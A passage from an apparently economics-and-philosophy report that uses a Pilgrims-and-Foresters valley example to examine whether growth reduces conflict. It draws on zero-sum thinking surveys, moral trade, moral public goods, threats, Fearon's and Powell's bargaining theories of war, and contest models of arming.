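Research on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's or group's gains tend to come at the expense of others, tests the effects of growth more directly. The anthropologist George Foster described this belief in rural Mexico in the 1960s and called it the "image of limited good". The belief makes sense in a village with a fixed amount of land, but people may hold it long after their circumstances have changed.

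Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026). They asked whether gains for one ethnic group, income class or trading country generally come at others' expense, and whether non-citizens' gains come at the expense of citizens. People who gave a zero-sum answer to one question tended to give one to the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

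Younger Americans were more inclined than older ones to think that someone else's gain is their loss, even though they grew up in a richer country. Chinoy and colleagues connect this to the economy each generation grew up in. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans rose by 12 to 88 per cent a decade, but since then the change has ranged from a 5 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. This fits Friedman's emphasis on the speed of growth, although the difference between generations could also be an effect of age.

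To separate age from growth, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which people of the same age in different countries had lived through very different economic conditions. Among 91,029 respondents, those whose countries had grown faster during their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms. Each additional percentage point of annual growth was associated with a score about 0.004 lower. An economy that grows by 5 per cent a year becomes more than two and a half times as rich in 20 years, yet someone raised in one would score only about 0.02 lower than someone raised in an economy that didn't grow. The relationship is statistically clear, but too small for growth to be the main reason people differ.

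Family history often mattered more. In the American survey, people who reported that an ancestor had been enslaved scored about 0.08 higher on zero-sum thinking than others of the same race, and immigrants scored about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar people born in the country. People whose families had risen in relative income over the generations were also less zero-sum, but those whose families had fallen were not significantly more zero-sum. If the effects of growth are similarly lopsided, stagnation may do less harm than Friedman fears.

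Chinoy and colleagues also found that people with a more zero-sum outlook were more in favour of restricting immigration, which supports the idea that growth encourages openness. But these people were also more in favour of taxing the rich to help the poor. If growth makes people's outlook less zero-sum, it could make them less willing to redistribute income. Friedman expected the opposite. Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), an account of his talk, lists generous public support for the poor among the benefits he attributed to growth.

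Zero-sum thinking is a belief about how the world works, so it can decline while people's aims stay far apart. A Pilgrim who grew up during a boom may believe that the Foresters' gains take nothing from her and still want shrines all over the hill. Her outlook would make it easier to agree with the Foresters about clinics and quarries, where both groups can gain, but it would mislead her about the hill, where one group's gain is the other's loss.

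## Values that never have enough: trade, shared projects and threats

If the Pilgrims have linear values, a growing treasury gives them a growing reason to grab.

Take the earlier gamble, in which a group tries to seize nine-tenths of the enlarged treasury and has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the expansion. With *K* as the growth factor and the original treasury as one unit, the attempt gives the Pilgrims on average

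0.9 × 0.9*K* + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.81*K* + 0.05.

An equal split gives the Pilgrims 0.5*K*, so the attempt is worth 0.31*K* + 0.05 more. The difference is about 5 coins when the treasury holds 15 and about 3,100 when it holds 10,000, the thousandfold expansion in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. On the logarithmic curve, the same attempt became worse than an equal split once the treasury had grown about two hundredfold. With linear values, however large the expansion, the attempt is better than an equal split and the Pilgrims would accept any risk of ruin below 44 per cent.

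But the equal share grows too, and the gain from grabbing falls slightly as a fraction of it, from 69 per cent at 15 coins to 62 per cent at 10,000. Growth changes the decision mainly when the cost of fighting is fixed. If a fight costs the Pilgrims 20 coins whatever the treasury holds, they will leave a treasury of 15 coins alone but try to seize one of more than about 63. If the Foresters hire more guards as they get richer, the cost of a fight rises with the treasury, and growth may not change the decision.

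Even groups with linear values can gain from bargaining. When the treasury holds 10,000 coins, the Pilgrims can expect about 8,100 from a grab and the Foresters about 900, because the fight destroys the other 1,000 on average. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 8,500 and 1,500. So linear values are more likely to prevent an equal split than to prevent peace, as long as each side can rely on the other to keep the bargain.

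### Trading across moral views

The two groups can also trade because they want to use the coins for different things. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines a moral trade as one made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but giving up meat would be a small sacrifice for him. He agrees to do it if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to poverty relief, and both think the deal makes the world better.

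People who directly oppose each other can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the two donations would cancel out, both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks a dollar achieves twice as much on their own side as on the other, each will value the two donations together at $500 to their own campaign. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

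A deal of this kind ends a wasteful contest without changing anyone's mind about guns. If the Pilgrims and the Foresters each spend 100 coins on advocates who argue about the hill, they could agree to spend all 200 on clinics instead. Once the valley is rich enough to have met such needs, the groups must find another cause that both still value, so growth can remove the shared causes that make these deals possible.

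Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A deposit that Paul would forfeit if he cheated can help with the first worry. The second is harder, because nobody can check what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself. In 2012 a website called Repledge set out to match donations to the Democrats with donations to the Republicans and send both to charity, but it closed before arranging any trades. Ord suspects it closed because of unresolved legal questions, while the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, says it lacked the money to run.

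Pelc asked about 4,300 Americans in 2024 whether they would accept a similar deal with an imaginary $100. In his first study, 86 per cent agreed to redirect a party donation to a charity they liked if a supporter of the other party did the same. The figure was 73 per cent when the donations were for and against abortion rights. His second study, in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and 88 per cent of moderate partisans and 78 per cent of strong ones agreed. Since no real money was involved, actual donors might well be less willing. The most common specific concern in the first study, which a quarter of people named as their main one, was that the other person wouldn't keep the bargain.

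Pelc also expects wealth to create new opportunities for moral trade. As Norwegians get richer, they may start to care about working conditions in Brazil as well as their own. That gives the two countries something new to disagree about, but Norway can now offer Brazil better access to its market in return for higher labour standards. Political polarisation reduces these opportunities. If people's views on every subject line up with their party, opponents share fewer causes, and fewer people care intensely about one issue and little about another.

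### When one side can have enough

Moral trade could achieve the most when one side's values are satiable. In an example from Forethought, which resembles Bostrom's compromise over hedonium, the majority gets the Milky Way, a smaller group of utilitarians gets every other reachable galaxy, and both groups get almost everything they want.

The smaller group could reach this arrangement without much power. Forethought compares such a group to a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Groups might also trade because they care about different kinds of star systems, because one wants its resources sooner, or because one is more willing to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

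The trade fails if the majority objects to what the utilitarians do in the other galaxies. It can also fail if the majority doesn't have to trade, for example because everyone votes on a single set of rules for all the galaxies. The majority could then ban something it dislikes only slightly, even if the minority values it above everything else.

### When neither side can

If both groups have linear values, and neither cares where or when it gets its resources, a galaxy is worth as much to one as to the other. Neither has anything to spare, so trade helps only if they can find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both value systems well.

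Shrines hidden in woodland might be one for the Pilgrims and the Foresters. Let *h* be the value of a coin spent on woodland shrines, as a fraction of its value when a group spends it on whatever it likes best, and let *h* be the same for both groups. A group that spends *R* coins alone gets *R* units of value. If two equally rich groups pool their money, each gets

*h* × 2*R*.

Pooling is therefore worthwhile if *h* is more than one half, and it can at most double what each group had. At *h* = 0.6, each gains 20 per cent whether the groups have ten coins or ten thousand, because *R* cancels out of the comparison.

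A hundred equally rich groups could in principle each gain a hundredfold, but only by creating something nearly ideal by all their standards. Forethought does not expect such a thing to exist in most cases. Even two groups with exacting values may struggle to find one. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, but if the most efficient way to produce bliss leaves no room for wisdom, *h* will be low for at least one group.

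Groups with similar values may gain least from trade, which Forethought calls a "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods and agree that no single act can honour both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she can probably gain more by trading with Claudia, since a temple with a garden could serve them both. Annie and Bob would also have a hybrid good if they accepted sharing one building on alternate days.

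Ord suggests that people in Annie and Bob's position could flip a coin. Suppose each can afford half a temple, but by pooling their money they can build a whole one for the winner's god. If a whole temple is worth three times as much as half a temple, the coin toss gives each of them, on average, one and a half times what they would get alone. If their values are strictly linear, a whole temple is worth only twice as much as half, and the toss gives them no more on average than building alone.

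The timing of a bargain matters too. Forethought points out that a deal struck while people are still poor might give most of them nearly all they want, whereas if the same people wait until they are very rich, they may have only linear preferences left to satisfy.

It is hard to say how many people would have linear values. Few people today have moral views about distant galaxies, but Forethought suspects that people with linear values would end up owning most of what lies far from Earth. People with diminishing returns would probably prefer a modest, guaranteed share near home to a gamble on remote galaxies, so they would sell their chance at those galaxies to people with linear values, who don't mind the risk.

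### A good that everyone values slightly

Linear groups can gain far more if they have even a weak interest in common. In the blog post *Moral public goods*, a kingdom has a thousand rich nobles and a million poor peasants. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares about a peasant's welfare only a millionth as much as about his own. Giving away a coin therefore brings him a hundredth of the satisfaction of keeping it. If a tax makes every noble give a coin, he loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand, which by his own values is worth ten times what he lost. So a noble who would never donate has good reason to vote for the tax.

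Forethought credits the idea of a "moral public good" to Paul Christiano, though it traces the underlying argument to the economist Milton Friedman. To show how much such goods could matter, it restores the third term that the earlier spending example left out:

*U* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*.

As before, *x* is a person's spending on basic needs, and *y* is her spending on a project that only she values. The new term, *g*, is everyone's total spending on a good that everybody values slightly, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000.

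Acting alone, a person still spends $400 on her needs and the other $9,600 on her own project, because a dollar for the shared good adds almost nothing to her utility. If all ten billion people agree to give whenever she does, each dollar she gives brings the shared good $10 billion. That is worth

10<sup>10</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05

to her, twice as much as a dollar for her own project. It is also worth more than a further dollar for her needs once she has spent $100 on them, since 1/(2√100) = 0.05. Everyone therefore keeps $100 and gives away $9,900.

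| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | All the rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, even though each gives up a project that she values five billion times as much per dollar as the shared good. A single owner gives nothing to the shared good because she has nobody to match her dollars.

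The agreement is worthwhile only if enough people join it. With fewer than five billion, a matched dollar is worth less than a dollar spent on a private project, so people spend nothing on the shared good, and this would still be true if each person were a hundred times richer. Once enough people have joined, almost every dollar of growth goes to something they all want.

An agreement like this would also lower the stakes of a fight over who owns what. If 99 per cent of everyone's money goes to the same shared good, it matters much less who holds the money, as long as the holder keeps to the agreement.

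### Why people would hold back

Each person would do even better if everyone else paid and she didn't. She could spend her $10,000 as she did without coordination, which is worth 260 to her, and still enjoy the shared good the others bought, worth another 495. Her utility would be 755, compared with 505 if she paid her share. Economists call this free-riding. If everyone does it, each person's utility falls back to 260.

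One possible remedy is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, a single refusal ruins the deal, but if only 90 per cent must, each person may refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who each value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own projects. Each would get $9 of benefit for $1, yet the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time if they value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as their own projects, but almost never if they value it 0.001 per cent as much, even though each would then get $900 of benefit for $1.

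Very advanced technology might even make free-riding easier. If people could edit their own values, someone who expected a contract to fund a shared good could make herself stop caring about that good, so that nobody would ask her to contribute. Everyone would have the same reason to do this, and if they all did, nobody would be left to support the good.

Forethought therefore favours wide ownership combined with a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. But taxes make people pay for things they don't value and may leave a minority's causes unfunded. A more speculative approach relies on evidential decision theory, under which people should consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, someone who gives to a shared good has evidence that the others are giving too. Free-riding would then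 be self-defeating, because it would be evidence that the others were also free-riding. This argument persuades only people who accept the theory and believe that such beings exist.

The calculation also depends on how people's values lead them to divide their spending. Forethought says people today typically spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared goods. People who do this won't spend more when coordination makes those goods cheaper.

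If people's private wants are satiable, concentrated wealth can do more for the shared good than wide ownership. Suppose each person wants one coin for herself and values a coin spent on the shared good a tenth as much. A single owner with 100 coins keeps one and gives 99. Five owners with 20 coins each keep one apiece and give 95 in total. They would do the same even if they coordinated, because if all five gave up their last coin, those five coins together would be worth only half as much to each owner as the one she gave up. Without coordination, wide ownership also tends to reduce giving when the value of private spending follows other curves, including the square root, because a rich person has already satisfied more of her private wants, while many poorer people each still have their own to satisfy.

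The most attractive agreement may not include everyone. Someone who values her nation's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would get ten times as much from an agreement among a billion compatriots as from one among ten billion people worldwide. Forethought does not see this as a source of conflict, and it thinks most people's values don't directly oppose one another. In the valley, though, the Pilgrims might pool their coins to build a temple on the hill, and the Foresters might pool theirs to keep the hill wild. Each group would have solved its free-rider problem, but the valley would then have two large, well-funded blocs with opposing aims. Esteban and Ray expect the most severe fighting in societies divided this way.

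### Threats

Moral trade also gives people a reason to behave badly. Ord points out that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. If Victoria pays him, she loses her money and the animals are no better off than before he began. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering such payments if they believed the offers made things worse.

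Refusing to make offers gives less protection when the other side acts first. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

The commitment is necessary because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. Suppose the Foresters value an old wood at 80 coins. The Pilgrims don't care about it, and burning it would cost them two coins. If the Pilgrims threaten to burn the wood unless they are paid, and the Foresters refuse, the Pilgrims have no reason to go ahead, so the threat isn't believable. It becomes believable if the Pilgrims first stake ten coins that they will lose if they back down. The Foresters would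 then rather pay anything up to 80 coins than lose the wood. But the Foresters could commit never to pay, which would make the threat pointless if the Pilgrims knew about it before staking their coins. If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, the wood burns and both are worse off.

Forethought's argument suggests several ways growth might make threats worse, although Forethought does not say that it does. Richer victims have more to hand over, and richer threateners can do more damage with the same small share of their wealth. A threatener with linear values also wants more however rich it is, whereas one with satiable values has little reason to extort anything once it is rich.

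Carrying out even a few threats could do great harm by the standards of people who give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. If 1 per cent of all resources go towards things a person hates, and she counts each unit spent that way as much as 100 units spent on things she loves, the harm slightly outweighs all the good that the other 99 per cent can do. If she weighs good and bad equally, she still gets 98 per cent of the possible value. Some harms may also take fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them, which would have the same effect.

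Growth can leave someone worse off in absolute terms if they can have enough good things but there is no limit to how bad things can get for them. The next table uses the satiable curve from the start of the report and assumes that 0.1 per cent of all coins are spent on carrying out threats, with each of those coins taking away ten points.

| Total coins | Value of the good things | Harm from threats | Net value |
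|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.1 | 90.8 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 1 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 10 | 89.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 | −900.0 |

She benefits from growth until the total reaches about 100 coins. After that, more coins add almost nothing to the good things in her world, but the harm keeps growing in proportion to the total. The harm would stop growing only if the share of coins spent on carrying out threats fell as fast as the total rose.

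The table also assumes that she judges goods and bads separately, with a limit only on the goods. She might instead weigh the goods against the bads first and apply the limit to the result. Extra goods could then make up for the harm. Forethought thinks people with such values would probably get most of what they want even if others carried out some threats, provided they didn't weigh bads very heavily.

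Shared projects could make a group easier to threaten, because members who agree about what they value may also agree about what they can't stand. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall. But members who care mainly about preventing bad things would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

Threats can do damage even if nobody ever carries them out. People whose morals forbid them to threaten others could lose most of their resources to people willing to do so. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would protect those who refuse to make them, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. Little research on threats is public, partly because researchers worry that publicity would make threats more common.

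## Why parties fight over a surplus they could divide

When the Pilgrims burn the wood to carry out their threat, both groups end up with less than they could have had by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examined the same puzzle in war. He asked why states that know a war will be destructive don't avoid it by agreeing beforehand to a settlement that reflects its likely result.

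Suppose the treasury holds 100 coins and the winner of a fight takes all of it. The odds are even, and fighting costs each group 10 coins. On average a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 coins to each group, so both prefer any split that gives the Pilgrims between 40 and 60. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. If the Pilgrims win a prize *V* with probability *p*, and the two groups' costs are *c<sub>P</sub>* and *c<sub>F</sub>*, the range for the Pilgrims' share runs from

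*pV* − *c<sub>P</sub>* to *pV* + *c<sub>F</sub>*.

Its width equals the total cost of fighting, so what growth does to the range depends on what it does to that cost.

| | Prize 100, costs 10 each | Prize 200, costs 10 each | Prize 200, costs 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fight to each group | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| Bargaining range in coins | 40 to 60 | 90 to 110 | 80 to 120 |
| Bargaining range as a share of the prize | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–60% |

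A larger prize never closes the range, but it narrows the range as a share of the prize if costs don't keep up.

Diminishing returns can again widen the range of splits that both groups prefer to fighting, because a group that values extra coins less and less also dislikes gambling for all or nothing. This holds even if fighting itself caused no losses. On the satiable curve from the start of the report, an even chance of winning 2 coins is worth half a coin for certain, or 25 per cent of the prize. An even chance of winning 100 coins is worth only about one coin for certain, or 1 per cent, so both groups would prefer almost any split of the 100 coins to a fight.

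Fearon shows that there is a range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, as long as neither side is risk-seeking and they can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks leaders nearly always meet the first condition, with Hitler as a possible exception. So the puzzle is why parties sometimes fail to reach a deal even when such a range exists.

### Bluffing and bad estimates

The groups may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose they could divide 100 coins, and fighting would cost each group 10. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each values the fight at 60 coins, and no split can give both of them that much. With these costs, no split satisfies both groups once their two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent. If the prize doubles and the costs don't change, the threshold falls to 110 per cent, so smaller mistakes about who would win can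 lead to a fight.

Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so a lasting disagreement must come from something only one side knows. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining the war plan to convince them might have ruined it.

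A party can also exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so the other side learns little from its claims. The other side must choose between a modest demand that is sure to succeed and a larger one that may start a war. Suppose the Foresters know their own chance of winning, but the Pilgrims know only that it lies between 40 and 60 per cent, with every value equally likely. The Pilgrims make a single demand, which the Foresters either accept or fight.

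If 100 coins are at stake and a fight would cost each side 10, the Pilgrims do best to demand 50, which even the strongest Foresters would accept. With 200 coins at stake, the most that all Foresters would accept is 90, but demanding 110 brings the Pilgrims 95 on average, even though the Foresters will fight half the time. If the Pilgrims instead know their odds of winning, but a fight could cost the Foresters anything from 0 to 20 coins, they do best to demand 5 coins more than half, whatever the size of the prize.

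| What the Pilgrims don't know | Risk of war, prize 100 | Prize 200, same costs | Prize 200, doubled costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong the Foresters are | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| What a fight would cost the Foresters | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In this example, growth raises the risk of a fight only when the uncertainty is about strength and the costs of fighting rise more slowly than the prize. It could lower the risk if those costs rose faster than the prize.

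Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that missing information explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for fighters to learn a good deal about each other. He also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, not because it had underestimated what would satisfy him.

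*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the obstacles Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, growth could change how often wars happen, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the next dispute will turn into one.

### When one side will soon be stronger

In a commitment problem, both sides know everything relevant and a good bargain exists, but one of them will later be able and willing to break it. Growth can create this problem when it makes one side stronger.

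Suppose the valley yields 100 coins every year, and a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of that. The odds are even now, but a new road will raise the Pilgrims' chance of winning to 80 per cent next year. If the Foresters fight now, they can expect half of the remaining 80 coins, or 40 a year. If they wait, the Pilgrims could expect 64 a year from a fight and won't settle for less, so the Foresters can keep at most 36.

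The Pilgrims would like to buy peace. The most they can hand over this year is all 100 coins, which is 60 more than the Foresters would get by fighting. But from next year the Foresters will get 4 fewer coins a year than if they had fought, so after 15 years they will have lost the 60 coins they gained. If the Foresters care enough about later years, they will attack now. A promise to go on paying more would suit both groups, but nobody can make the Pilgrims keep it.

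Powell gives the general condition. If *Δ* is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys, a sufficiently patient rival attacks when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. The Foresters would have been willing to wait if the rise had been less than 25 percentage points.

The road might also make everyone richer. Suppose it doubles the valley's income from next year, whoever controls the valley. If the Foresters fight now, they can expect 80 coins a year once the road opens. If they wait, they can keep at most 72. Patient Foresters will therefore attack, even though 72 is far more than the 50 they get from an equal split today. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear a later attack. If a fight would also wreck the road and cancel the doubling, fighting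 would bring only 40 coins a year and the Foresters would do better to wait.

The speed of a shift in the odds matters as well as its size. If the same shift took three years, the Pilgrims could hand over everything for three years, and in the original example it would take 45 years for the Foresters to regret waiting. This fits Powell's conclusion that the dangerous shifts are large and rapid.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) connect the mechanism to differences between countries in economic or military growth. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing power would let it push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*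 applies the argument to states racing to build a superintelligent machine, which would be an extreme case of growth that arms one side.

One remedy is for the growing side to give away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory often had to let their rivals make matching gains. The Pilgrims could let the Foresters run half the road, which would cost them income but might prevent an attack.

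An advantage to attacking first can also prevent a peaceful split, even when resources aren't growing. If each group has better odds when it strikes first, neither can trust the other not to attack. With 100 coins at stake and a total fighting cost of 20, no peaceful split is stable if a group's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it waits to be attacked. With 200 coins and the same costs, the threshold falls to 10 points. Fearon thinks such advantages rarely cause wars on their own, but they leave less room for a deal when other problems arise.

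Concessions can also be dangerous if they give the other side a source of strength. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that a series of small concessions need not end in fighting if each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The danger arises when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds sharply. Conceding an oil field could do the same, because its revenue can pay for an army.

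### The price of keeping the peace

Powell also considers the case where peace costs money to maintain because parties must pay for guards every year to deter an attack. Suppose each group gets 50 of the valley's 100 coins and spends 15 on guards, keeping 35. A fight would destroy a fifth of the valley's income but remove the loser, so the winner would no longer need guards. Each group would have an even chance of getting the remaining 80 coins, worth 40 on average, so both would rather fight than keep 35.

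In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

Growth makes peace the better choice if the cost of deterrence stays fixed. When the valley yields 200 coins and each group still spends 15 on guards, peace leaves each with 85, while fighting for an even chance at 160 is worth 80 on average. If spending on guards also doubles, peace leaves each with 70, and both groups still prefer to fight.

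Leaders may have their own reasons to refuse a good settlement. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction expects a victory to help it stay in power, and rivals at home can't credibly promise it a fair share if it makes peace and then loses office. The faction may therefore prefer a larger share of a country that war has made poorer. In his formula, the temptation to fight depends on how much more the faction in power gets than the faction out of power, not on the size of the country's income.

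### Stakes that do not divide

A third obstacle is that the parties may want something they can't split. Fearon mentions abortion in domestic politics and the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War in 1870. He finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because parties can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to divide construction contracts.

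Powell goes further and treats indivisible stakes as commitment problems. Suppose the hill is worth 100 coins to each group, a fight costs each 10, and each is equally likely to win. A fight is then worth 40 to each on average, while tossing a coin for the hill is worth 50. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get 40 on average by fighting, so the toss works only if someone can make the loser accept it.

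Growth should make side payments easier, since a richer group can offer more for disputed land. But leaders must be willing to take the money. Princes once bought and sold land freely, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. According to Fearon, the rise of nationalism made such trades harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even though their countries were growing richer.

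### What arming costs when nobody fights

A bargain can spare groups the losses of fighting, but they may still spend resources on arming because a group with more guards can demand better terms. Contest models measure this spending. *The theory of contests*, a survey of these models, gives each party's payoff as its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends.

Let one party spend *g* while the others spend *G* in total. Its payoff is

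*V* · *g*/(*g* + *G*) − *g*.

The party raises its spending until another coin adds exactly one coin to its expected winnings:

*V* · *G*/(*g* + *G*)² = 1.

If all *n* parties are alike, *G* is (*n* − 1)*g*, and solving for *g* gives

*g* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

| Number of parties | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
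| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

Two parties fighting over a prize waste half of it whether it is 10 coins or 10,000, so doubling the prize doubles both the waste and what each party has left. *Economics of Conflict* also concludes that a richer prize brings more conflict but still leaves the parties better off. Growth therefore seems to make things worse if we measure conflict by spending on arms, even though the parties themselves would say it made things better.

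The waste is smaller if spending has less influence on who wins. *Economics of Conflict* represents this by raising each side's spending to a power *m* in the formula for the odds. Two equal sides competing for a prize worth *V* then spend *mV*/4 each. With *m* at 0.2, together they waste a tenth of the prize, however large it is.

### What breaks the proportion

Diminishing returns are one change that breaks the link between a prize's size and what people put into winning it, provided the burden of fighting doesn't diminish in the same way. Suppose the groups fight with hard labour and at some danger, and each values a prize of *V* coins as much as avoiding 100*V*/(*V* + 100) units of effort. Each then puts in a quarter of that amount. This comes to 12.5 units for a prize of 100 coins and 24.8 units for a prize of 10,000, so making the prize a hundred times larger only about doubles the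 effort.

If the groups pay in coins and divide the treasury in proportion to their spending, the curve makes no difference, because each group wants to finish with as many coins as possible, however little it values the last one.

Limited means can also keep spending on conflict down. If two groups have only 10 coins each to spend on guards, they will spend all 20 whether the prize is 100 coins or 1,000, so the waste falls from 20 per cent of the smaller prize to 2 per cent of the larger one. This limit protects a valley that has just found gold underground better than one whose people already have money, and it disappears if they can borrow against the gold.

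An advantage for defenders also reduces the fraction of the prize wasted, though spending still rises with the prize. The economists Grossman and Kim used a version of the contest formula in which one side's coin counts for more than the other's. If a defender's coin counts nine times as much as an attacker's, each side spends 9 per cent of the prize instead of 25.

Whether growth leads groups to arm also depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the usual formula, where success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, with one where it depends on the difference. Under the ratio formula, complete disarmament can't last, because a group without guards loses everything to a rival with one. The difference formula leaves the unarmed group some chance against a small force. If, under the difference formula,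 each guard costs a coin and raises its side's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when the sides are level, neither group gains by arming first for a prize of less than 40 coins. Above 40 coins, each gains by doing so, which means growth could start an arms race between groups that had been at peace without arms.

### When people could work instead

In a fuller model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, which builds on Hirshleifer's work, two groups each divide their resources between arms and production, then compete for their combined output. When *m* is 1 and the groups are alike, each puts half of its resources into arms. Doubling everyone's resources doesn't change that fraction. Doubling everyone's productivity doesn't change it either, because work produces more but there is also more to seize.

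When groups start with unequal resources, fighting leaves them more equal, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. If one group has 28 units and the other 12, each puts 10 into arms. They produce 20 with what remains, and each ends up with half of it, because the poorer group gives up less by fighting.

Uneven productivity can increase the waste. Suppose both groups have 20 units, and one becomes four times as productive as the other. The productive group now loses more output for each unit it puts into arms, so it puts in about 8 units while the other puts in 17. Together they use 62.5 per cent of their resources on arms, up from half. The productive group gets only a third of the output, though both groups are richer than before.

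In all these cases, a thief can take the rewards of work. If wages are safe from theft, better pay does draw people away from fighting. Suppose two groups contest a treasury of 400 coins, and a guard could otherwise earn 5 coins in a secure job. Each group gives up 100 coins' worth of work to contest the treasury, which means 20 guards. If the wage doubles to 10 coins, each group keeps only 10 guards. If the treasury doubles instead, each keeps 40, and if both double, each still keeps 20. Booms should therefore reduce fighting when they mainly raise pay and increase it when they mainly enrich the treasury.

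Better pay for other work reduces the waste by less than the drop in the number of guards suggests, because each remaining guard gives up more income. Ten guards who could each earn 10 coins elsewhere give up 100 coins in total, the same as twenty who could each earn 5. Higher wages may therefore mean fewer armed people, and perhaps less bloodshed, without saving the group any money.

### When the parties also want different things

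These models mostly assume that a coin its rival controls is worth nothing to a group, but its worth depends on how much the groups' values differ. Let *s* be the worth to each group of a coin that the other controls. If both groups would spend it on clinics that everyone can use, *s* may be close to 1. If the other group would spend it on something the first group hates, *s* is below zero. The stake is then (1 − *s*)*V*, and two equal groups each spend a quarter of that amount competing. The next table uses a prize of 100 coins, and the bargaining range again assumes even odds and a fighting cost of 10 coins for each group.

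| Worth of a coin the other group controls | Bargaining range | Share of the prize spent in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 to 70 | 25% |
| 0 | 40 to 60 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 43 to 57 | 75% |
| −1 | 45 to 55 | 100% |

Opposed values leave less room for a bargain and make arming more attractive, even when nobody's resources have changed.

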